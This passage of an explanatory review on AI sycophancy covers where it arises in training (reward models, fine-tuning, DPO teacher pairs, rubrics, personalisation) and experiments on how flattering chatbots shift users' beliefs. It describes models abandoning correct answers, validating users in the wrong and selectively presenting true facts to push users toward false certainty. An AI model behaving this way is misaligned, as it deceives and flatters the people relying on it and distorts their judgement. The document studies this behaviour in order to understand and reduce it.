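Here m₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers and m₀ is the average weight of corrections. In the worked example, λ is ½ × ln(7.39/2.72), which is 0.5. Agreement and correction then receive the same reward, and the rate goes back to 30%. The penalty changes only the balance between the two groups. Within each group, preference training still makes clearer or more helpful answers more likely.

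A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. Either version requires a program that reliably detects agreement during training and someone who knows which beliefs are false. That is feasible for quiz questions but much harder for a letter about a bus lane, where an assistant can endorse a weak argument by not mentioning its weakness. A model trained with the penalty may also learn forms of agreement that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty on a real model. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward when choosing the best of several answers.

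Their own experiments tested whether the conditions for amplification occur in practice, using quiz questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and thinks it can but isn't sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts, while the reward models favoured correction on most of them.

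The researchers then had a fine-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the selected answer became more sycophantic if the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic if it favoured correction. Both changes were in the direction the theory predicted. The 30–40% figure is less certain because the researchers produced the agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user, and the reward models may have scored those answers higher for their encouraging style.

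### Models are already sycophantic before preference training

The minimal penalty only brings a model back to its starting rate of sycophancy, which is little help if the starting model is already sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured how sycophantic starting models are in SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small model families whose developers had published a copy of the model from each stage of training.

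They used three tests. The rebuttal test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user disputes it. The user may claim to be an expert or cite an invented paper. In the opinion test, a user describes himself and his views and asks the model to choose between two positions, so agreeing with the user 50% of the time would be neutral. The social test uses requests for personal advice and measures how often the model comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem.

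| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
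| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the fine-tuned model already had at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in four others. Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3. Its largest increase after fine-tuning, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came from a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers rather than from preference training.

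These results are hard to reconcile with the view that sycophancy begins only when models are trained on human ratings. They are consistent with the theorem, under which preference training can raise or lower agreement depending on what the reward favours.

### Different kinds of sycophancy appear at different stages

Models learn emotional validation mainly during fine-tuning. In coherent answers to open-ended requests for advice, the base models validated the user's feelings 37–47% of the time and the fine-tuned models 65–84%, compared with 19% for human respondents. Fine-tuned models also avoided giving direct guidance more often, with a similar increase. But the base models already accepted the user's framing in more than 90% of coherent answers, compared with 63% for humans, and fine-tuning changed this little. The shopkeeper's assistant might therefore have learned to praise him from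 example conversations, while its habit of accepting his premises could come from the text it was first trained on.

Giving in to rebuttals was also common in the base models, and all three fine-tuned models did it less than their base versions. This may not be sycophancy in a base model, which continues a text without trying to please anyone. In much written dialogue, a person who objects to an answer is right, and a corrected answer follows. The test may also have encouraged the models to give in, since the prompt for base models ended with the label "Revised Answer". SmolLM3 had an extra stage between base training and fine-tuning, after which it gave in only 24.5% of the time, but fine-tuning then more than doubled the rate.

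The averages in the table hide some large effects of preference training. One part of the social test uses posts from a forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. For these posts, preference training raised OLMo 3's rate of emotional validation from 74.0% to 87.6% and its rate of indirect answers from 65.8% to 83.9%, but lowered its rate of accepting the poster's framing from 87.7% to 70.5%. Because these changes go in opposite directions, much of their effect cancels out in a single average.

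Yang and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of forum posts that described the same dispute from each party's perspective. After fine-tuning, the three models told both parties that they were not at fault in 71–98% of pairs. This may partly reflect a fixed tendency to choose that verdict, which OLMo 3's base model gave on almost every post, but either way both parties would come away believing they were right.

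Yang and colleagues also tried to identify which training data made the models sycophantic. They compared a model's internal activity when it agreed and when it disagreed, and treated the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". Strengthening activity along this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic but hardly changed OLMo 3. The researchers then measured how strongly each training example activated the direction. Fine-tuning and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning, and many of the high scorers involved personas.

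However, I would not put much weight on the number of examples. Preference training teaches a model from the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, and in all three families the chosen answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction. A small dataset in which that difference is consistent could change a model more than a large one in which it isn't.

### Sycophancy can spread through neutral data

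In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report such a contrast in OLMo 3's preference data. They asked models multiple-choice questions that all of them could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference training.

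OLMo 3's developers did not rely on human raters for this stage. For about half of the preference pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The model being trained is meant to improve by learning what makes the large model's answers better. But Qwen3-32B also gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the trained model learned that difference too.

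The training method helps to explain how. OLMo 3 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model. If one teacher writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the choices is

ln(probability that the chosen teacher writes the answer ÷ probability that the rejected teacher writes it)

This reward is high for anything the large model is more likely to write, regardless of quality. Blank and colleagues therefore expected a student's sycophancy to follow the logarithm of the ratio of its two teachers' sycophancy rates. They trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers, and this logarithm accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. Trained on the Qwen pairs alone, OLMo 3 gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the tiny model's answers were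 the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The preference data looked harmless. Only 4% of it consisted of multi-turn conversations, and a search found just 11 examples of users correcting a fact, in which the model never gave in wrongly. Blank and colleagues also checked whether the data rewarded agreement in general, as Shapira and colleagues' account of rater bias would suggest. An AI judge found agreement in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

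OLMo 3's preference data thus favoured correction wherever the subject came up, but training on it still made the model give in more often. This is consistent with the covariance theorem, which takes the reward as given, because the reward implied by the Qwen pairs may favour giving in to challenges that the data never included. The result doesn't fit the idea that somebody must first have preferred agreement.

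The researchers removed up to 60,000 suspicious examples using a filtering method that had worked on another unwanted behaviour, but this had little effect. The signal seems to be spread thinly across the whole dataset, since a random 75,000 examples were enough to produce the full increase. Training the student only on the chosen answers produced less than half the increase. Six other methods that learn from pairs of chosen and rejected answers did at least as badly as DPO.

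Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test showed an increase of only 3.3 points for OLMo 3 at the same stage, compared with 20 in Blank and colleagues' test. The most likely reason is that Yang and colleagues' rebuttals applied more pressure. They named a specific wrong answer and often supported it with invented evidence, and the fine-tuned model already gave in to 60.5% of them. Blank and colleagues' main challenges didn't name an alternative, so the model started at 12% and had more room to get worse. When Blank and colleagues tried challenges that did name one, every model gave in more often. This explanation is still a guess, because nobody has run both tests under matched conditions.

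Both teams found that Tülu 3 became slightly less likely to give in after preference training. Its developers had collected answers from a varied pool of models and had an AI judge pick the better ones. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with Qwen pairs, the rate at which the model gave in more than doubled. The same fine-tuned model therefore became more or less sycophantic depending on which models wrote the answers in its preference data.

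### What human raters reward

Many developers do use human ratings, and the standard explanation might still be right in those cases. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three public datasets of human comparisons. They point out that agreeing with a true claim isn't sycophancy, so they classified each user's claim by whether it was valid and each answer by how much it agreed with the claim.

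In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. That gap of 10.6 percentage points compares with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak, and that much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate.

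I think the word "weak" could mislead, because training can amplify a weak preference. Leaving out ties, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, close to the 62% in the worked example. But that example covered only false beliefs, while these totals include many true ones. The results for false or doubtful claims are more revealing, and they differ across datasets. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but in Community Alignment they favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

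The datasets also differ in who gave the ratings and how they were asked. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users comparing models. For HH-RLHF, paid workers were asked to judge as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that these settings led people to judge differently, although the questions differed too. If they are right, how much a model learns to favor agreement depends partly on how its developer asked for ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the labels but did not train a model on them, so they can't say how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

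Developers could replace human raters with an AI judge that scores answers against written criteria, and Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach. But written criteria can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write scoring rubrics for attractive values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid correcting users, even when the users are factually wrong.

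They then trained a small Llama model against rubrics for 20 such values, and against paired rubrics that favoured the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement occurred 39.9% of the time in models trained to emphasise the values and 36.9% of the time in models trained on the opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 pairs and was still growing. But the researchers had selected these values because they were likely to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random produced effects in both directions. A developer who writes the criteria carefully could probably avoid much of this problem.

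### Personalisation adds sycophancy after training

Sycophancy can also increase after training, when a product gives the model information about its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite undeserved agreement, some immediately preceded by a paragraph about the user. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the effect depends on the model treating the information as relevant.

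Past conversations had a smaller effect. Without a profile, a long conversation with personal content raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversation was someone else's. A long conversation about science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points, which suggests that length did not cause the increase. The profile also had less effect when a long conversation came between it and the question.

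All 14 models became more sycophantic when given a matching profile, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic and the messages were written to provoke agreement, so these figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The results still show that a developer can make the same model more or less sycophantic by deciding what it remembers and when it uses that memory. For example, the shopkeeper's assistant could use his profile to get his address right but ignore it when he asks whether his argument is sound.

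### Users' tastes or developers' choices

The strongest evidence against users' tastes as the cause comes from Blank and colleagues' experiments, where sycophancy rose even though nobody rated anything for agreeableness. The developers' choice of teachers caused that increase, but they may not have been able to avoid it without making the model worse. Swapping the labels cut the rate to 0.6% but also trained the student to prefer a tiny model's answers, which would presumably make it a poor assistant. Choosing answers from a varied pool, as Tülu 3's developers did, is a more realistic alternative. Blank and colleagues also found that larger and more capable models were often more sycophantic, so a developer looking for the best teacher may well pick a sycophantic one without noticing.

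Yang and colleagues likewise blame developers' choices of data more than users' preferences, but their evidence can't fully separate the two. Stronger models wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had been through preference training themselves, so human raters' preference for agreement could have reached the small models through them. They looked for signs of this by scoring one dataset of human preferences, which activated the sycophancy direction less than either the fine-tuning or the preference data did, but one dataset isn't enough to settle the question. The same uncertainty applies to Qwen3-32B, since nobody has traced where its sycophancy came from.

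The standard explanation, that sycophancy comes only from human preferences, still has some support. Reward models trained on human comparisons favoured agreement with false claims on a large minority of prompts, and Chatbot Arena's voters often rewarded it. OpenAI also blamed an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 on giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. But human preferences are not the only source of sycophancy.

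All the stage-by-stage evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far smaller than the leading commercial systems. SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 also used much the same preference data, so the evidence is less varied than it looks. AI judges scored most of the tests. The companies that make the largest models don't publish copies from each training stage, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on those models.

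Outsiders can compare finished products, though, and the differences are large. Without any profile, the 14 models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test agreed inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time. The messages were artificial, and a model could get a low score by challenging everything, including true claims. But a rate near zero from a widely used model is strong evidence against the claim that any usable assistant must flatter its users as much as some of these models do. Whether a candid assistant can keep its users depends on whether they want flattery, which is a separate question from how it was trained.

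## Does sycophancy distort people's judgement, and do users want it?

The praise for the shopkeeper's letter harmed him only if it changed what he thought or did. It may have made him surer that the bus lane would ruin him, or he may have ignored the praise and picked up a useful point about loading bays. Two large experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on which is more likely. In one, people who discussed a quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they had been right. In the other, a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from the choice they had first favoured.

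### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models approve of what users have done. They gave the models 3,027 requests for general advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions (such as forging a supervisor's signature), and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had voted that the poster was in the wrong in all 2,000 cases. An AI judge then counted how many of the replies that took a clear position sided with the user.

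The models approved of the user's conduct in 51% of the Reddit disputes and 47% of the harmful actions. For general advice, they approved "48% more" than human respondents, who approved 39% of the time. The widely quoted summary is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treats this as a relative increase, but the labels on the article's charts suggest a gap in percentage points, and 49 is about the average of 48, 51 and 47. The models' approval rate for general advice would be about 58% if the increase is relative and 87% if it is in percentage points. The Reddit result also calls for caution because the researchers chose posts for which the human approval rate was zero.

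Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from one of four Reddit posts and read one reply that either approved of their conduct or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with an approving or a disapproving chatbot. The approving chatbot took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

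| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, approving vs disapproving AI | Willingness to make amends, approving vs disapproving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points | −1.45 points |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points | −1.03 points |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points | −0.49 points |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had a settled view of what had happened. Even then, participants' belief that they were right was about 25% higher after the approving chat, and their willingness to make amends was about 10% lower. In letters to the other person, half of the participants who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had not. This may be partly because the approving replies mentioned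 the other person's point of view less often.

A warm tone influenced these judgements no more than a neutral one. People also trusted the same reply less when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would therefore probably not protect them.

Everybody received advice from a chatbot, so these results don't show that people would have judged better without one. Scientific American reports that the researchers told the comparison model to be critical of the user but polite. If the critical model made people humbler and the approving one had no effect, the table would look much the same. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and say that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

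### Economic decisions with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did include people who received no advice. They recruited 1,510 American adults, who each made ten of 30 possible decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a share fund, or how much tax a hypothetical person owed. An earlier research team had assembled most of the tasks from experts' suggestions, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick the ones most likely to give a particular result. Money was at stake in 24 of the 30 tasks.

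Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first talked for up to four minutes with one of two chatbots. The ordinary chatbot had instructions meant to imitate products such as ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions, plus another to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Both ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

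Conlon and Schwardmann call the gap between the two sides "polarization":

polarisation = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

"Up" means towards the larger number or the more active option, such as sending the stranger a substantial amount. The gap widens if a chatbot pushes everyone further in the direction they already favoured, and narrows if it makes them reconsider.

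The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration for the user's leaning than one against it, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's side. In all thirty tasks, it was also more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical.

Yet talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together. Without a chatbot, the two sides were 1.03 standard deviations apart. With it, the gap was 0.22 smaller, or about a fifth. Both sides moved by similar amounts. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, although only 10 of those reductions met even a lenient standard of statistical significance. The only significant increase was in a task where people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. Results were similar for moral and non-moral tasks, and for tasks with and without a correct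 answer.

Moving away from a first inclination isn't necessarily an improvement. The ordinary chatbot's advice did help on tasks with a correct answer, where it reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. For the other tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann treat people's increased certainty that they had chosen well as a sign of better decisions. That is weaker evidence, because people's confidence was not a reliable guide to how much the advice had helped them. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by more than the ordinary one but apparently reduced errors by less.

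Making the chatbot more sycophantic cancelled nearly all of the movement that the ordinary chatbot produced, but it did not push people beyond where they would have ended up alone. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of considerations were on the user's side, and the gap between the two groups was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

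Conlon and Schwardmann also tested other explanations for the narrowing. If people were reacting against obvious flattery, the more flattering chatbot should have narrowed the gap more, but it narrowed it less. If the conversation just gave people time to think, the effect should have been larger in tasks where they took longer, but it wasn't. Random noise wouldn't have made people's answers more accurate. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot gave people information they lacked, even though it favoured their side.

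Few researchers expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, recruited through mailing lists in experimental economics, the psychology of judgement and human–computer interaction. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. When asked to assume that it was, 82% predicted that it would push people's choices apart, and only 10% predicted a narrowing as large as the real one. (For this comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann used a slightly different measure for three yes-or-no tasks, which gave a narrowing of 0.13.) Six of the 249 predicted both that the chatbot would bring choices together and that sycophancy would work against this. The experts seem to have been right about the direction of sycophancy's effect but to have underestimated the effect of the rest of the conversation.

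### Political attitudes and overconfidence

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants on abortion, gun control, immigration and universal healthcare. People probably care more about these issues than about a laboratory game. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

In the first two experiments described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), participants discussed a political issue with an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to validate their views, or one instructed to question them. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. People who had talked to the validating chatbot held more extreme views afterwards and were more certain of them, while the questioning chatbot had the opposite effect.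 The validating chatbot also led more people to consider themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

However, Conlon and Schwardmann report that the ordinary chatbots in these experiments had no effect on political attitudes. The harmful effect appeared when researchers made the chatbot more validating than usual. Ordinary sycophancy did not push people's views apart in the economic tasks either.

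The third experiment separated the facts in a chatbot's replies from its manner. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, while others validated or disagreed with the participant without giving any facts. Rathje and colleagues found that the one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while their enjoyment of the conversation came from validation. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. An assistant might therefore be able to stay friendly without misleading its users if it didn't choose its facts to suit them.

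### How true facts can mislead a rational person

True but one-sided facts can mislead even a careful thinker. Suppose the shopkeeper thinks there is a 50% chance that bus lanes reduce trade, when in fact they don't. His assistant can look up reports on other streets with bus lanes. Some streets lose trade for unrelated reasons, so 2 in 5 reports show a fall. If bus lanes did reduce trade, 3 in 5 would.

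By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence, each report of a fall multiplies the shopkeeper's odds that bus lanes reduce trade by

(3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5

and each report of no fall divides them by 1.5. An impartial assistant that passes on 25 reports at random will give him, on average, 10 that show a fall and 15 that don't. His odds become 1.5^(10 − 15) ≈ 0.13, so he now thinks there is only a 12% chance that bus lanes reduce trade.

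Before each reply, a sycophantic assistant looks at two reports and passes on one that supports what the user has just said, if it can. Suppose the user keeps saying that bus lanes reduce trade. The assistant finds no supporting report only when neither shows a fall, which happens 3/5 × 3/5 = 36% of the time. The user therefore hears about a fall in 64% of replies, or 16 out of 25. His odds that bus lanes reduce trade become 1.5^(16 − 9) ≈ 17, so he is 94% sure of this false claim.

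Every report was true and his arithmetic was correct, but he wrongly assumed that the assistant had picked the reports at random. If he had known how it chose them, he would have seen that it would usually find a supporting report whether he was right (84% of the time) or wrong (64%). He would also have given much more weight to the nine replies in which it found none, and the same 25 replies would have left him only 5% sure.

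This is a simplified version of a model by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). They wanted to explain why some people become convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, though a collection of cases can't show how common the problem is or prove that sycophancy caused it.

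In each simulated conversation, a user has 100 exchanges with a chatbot. Each time, he states one of two views, with a probability that matches his current belief, and the chatbot replies either sycophantically or impartially. Chandra and colleagues varied how often the replies were sycophantic, ran 10,000 conversations at each level, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false view. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic and could invent evidence. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies raised the rate measurably.

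They then tried two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true facts helped but did not solve the problem, for the reason the shopkeeper's example shows. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic helped more, but they still had to work out how sycophantic it was, and could be misled when it was impartial often enough to seem trustworthy. Very sycophantic chatbots misled warned users less often because the bias was easy to detect. Combining the remedies reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. A biased selection of true facts misled warned users more than invented facts did, probably because it left fewer signs of bias.

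The user in these simulations reasons ideally, but he never reads a newspaper or asks a neighbour, so the chatbot controls everything he learns. The model shows that intelligence and accurate information aren't enough to protect someone in that position, but it can't show how many people are in it.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a related result by a different route. In their model, the user shares a hypothesis, and the chatbot produces an example of what he would see if it were true. The user treats the example as independent evidence. Averaged over the hypotheses that users might share and the examples they might receive,

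average belief in a hypothesis after the example = belief in it before

So each user grows more certain, but users as a group learn nothing. If everyone starts by giving an idea a 30% chance of being true, then after a long enough conversation about 30% of them will be nearly certain it is true and the rest nearly certain it is false, whatever the facts are.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. Most people think of something like "goes up by two", but the rule was that all three numbers had to be even. After each guess, a chatbot offered another sequence that fitted the rule.

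| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule about as rarely as people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, and both groups became more confident. People who were given random sequences found the rule about five times as often, because the sequences often broke the pattern they had in mind.

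However, sycophancy may not explain the ordinary chatbot's poor result. A model given 2-4-6 may continue with 8-10-12 because it looks like the natural next step, whatever the user has guessed. Batista and Griffiths suggest several other reasons why it produced confirming sequences, including training that rewards agreement, but they did not test them. Nobody did the puzzle without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether using the ordinary one was worse than using none. Contradicting people's guesses reduced overconfidence much more than confirming them did, but the difference in how many people found the rule was not statistically significant.

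### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The main reason is that Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with none. Both studies found that a more sycophantic chatbot leaves people closer to the view they started with than a less sycophantic one does. Only Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment and the political experiments had a control group that could show whether a sycophantic chatbot is worse than no advice.

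The subject matter also differed. A chatbot can tell someone how tax bands work or what a share fund might lose in a bad year, even while praising his plan. In a quarrel, the user usually most needs to hear the other person's side, but the chatbot knows only what he has told it. Unless it encourages him to imagine that side, it can say little that would change his mind. Conlon and Schwardmann's moral tasks don't settle this, because sharing $3 with a stranger doesn't threaten anyone's picture of himself as a good friend. The researchers accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or self-esteem is involved.

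The studies also measured different things. Participants in the conflict experiments reported what they intended to do, which had no consequences for them, although their letters provide some evidence of behaviour. Participants in the economic tasks could often earn money by making a good decision, which gave them a reason to look for useful advice among the compliments.

The Bayesian models predict more harm than researchers found in the economic tasks, probably because the models assume every fact is new to the user. A person who leans towards the savings account has already thought of the risk in shares, so hearing it again should change little. If the chatbot then mentions the higher expected return on shares, that one opposing point could outweigh several familiar ones. Users may also have learned to discount a chatbot's enthusiasm. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest both explanations but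 did not test them separately. Their conversations also lasted only about three minutes, whereas Chandra and colleagues simulated 100 exchanges, in which small biases could build up.

### Do users want sycophancy?

Users appear to want sycophancy. In the conflict experiments, people rated approving replies 9–15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. They also trusted the approving AI 6–9% more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair" even when it had only repeated their view. In the political experiments, people chose validating chatbots over disagreeable ones, which they considered biased. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have "perverse incentives" to keep sycophancy, since the feature that causes harm also brings people back.

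Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for more sycophancy. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task, though this difference was not significant at the usual level. The choice had a small chance of taking effect, so it was more than an opinion. Participants cared more about the model, choosing GPT-5.2 again about 5.6 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4o.

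These findings are compatible, because the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. People may like validation up to roughly the level that current products provide, and get nothing from additional validation. Conlon and Schwardmann think companies may already have adjusted their models to suit this preference.

Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs of a race towards more flattery by sending their 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the enhanced one. Sycophancy has trended only slightly upward since 2024, and that trend could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann find this reassuring, and it is evidence against such a race. But the messages all concerned the same thirty tasks, so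 the models might rank differently on a quarrel or a political argument.

None of these experiments tested demand for the candid assistant that critics of sycophancy want. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot that was less sycophantic than normal. The alternatives in the other two studies disapproved of the user or challenged his beliefs regardless of the merits of his case, so it is unsurprising that people disliked them. A candid assistant would tell the shopkeeper that his point about deliveries is sound and that his trade figure is out of date. It is still unclear whether he would prefer that to plain praise, and the argument that competition rewards sycophancy depends heavily on the answer.

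People may also like AI responses that are bad for them later. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including one that lasted three weeks. Sycophantic AI gave people emotional support straight away, but over time they found dealing with other people harder and less rewarding. Ratings taken straight after a chat would not capture this kind of harm.

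The evidence on who uses AI and for what is somewhat more encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more likely to want a chatbot for tasks with a correct answer than for moral tasks. They did not seek it out where it pushed them further towards their first inclination. People who used AI at least weekly also moved away from their leanings more than occasional users did. But the participants were choosing among tasks set by researchers, and someone who opens a chatbot after an argument with his sister may be looking for comfort.

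### From individual judgement to public reasoning

The best-supported harm to individuals is that advice taking their side in a personal conflict leaves them surer that they were right and less willing to make amends than advice that doesn't. Chatbots deliberately made more validating can also harden political attitudes. There is no good evidence that an ordinary assistant makes the average person's judgement worse than having no assistant, and for economic decisions the evidence suggests that it improves judgement. But the average could hide serious harm to a few people who spend weeks talking to a chatbot and almost nobody else.

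Nobody in the conflict, economic or political experiments argued with another participant afterwards, so any harm to public reasoning is an inference. The shopkeeper will take his letter to a council meeting, where the cyclist from across the road may point out the old figure. Other people's objections could supply the evidence his assistant left out, a correction the simulated users lack. But if he arrives more certain and less ready to admit a mistake, he may not listen. The letters in the conflict experiments suggest this could happen, though apologising to a friend is quite different from conceding a point about traffic.

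It is also uncertain whether sycophancy divides a society. If assistants strengthened whatever each user already believed, the shopkeeper and the cyclist would move further apart, and the simulations show how this could happen even to people who began with identical beliefs. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people on opposite sides moved closer together, but few of the tasks involved public questions. One that did concerned a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation, which is not an issue people have protested over. The convergence may not be wholly good. If people moved closer because they had all heard the same considerations from the same model, their choices may have become less varied as well as better informed.

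## Why do AI systems give similar answers, and can that be changed?

If the forty residents who objected to the bus lane all used the same assistant, their letters may have been similar because a model gives much the same answer each time anyone asks (repetition within one model). Using a mix of products would then make the letters more varied, unless assistants from rival companies also give much the same answer as each other (similarity between models).

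### Measuring similarity

Two letters can make the same objection in different words, so counting shared words isn't enough. Researchers usually rely on text embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a passage, and passages with related meanings get similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two answers, their cosine similarity is

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

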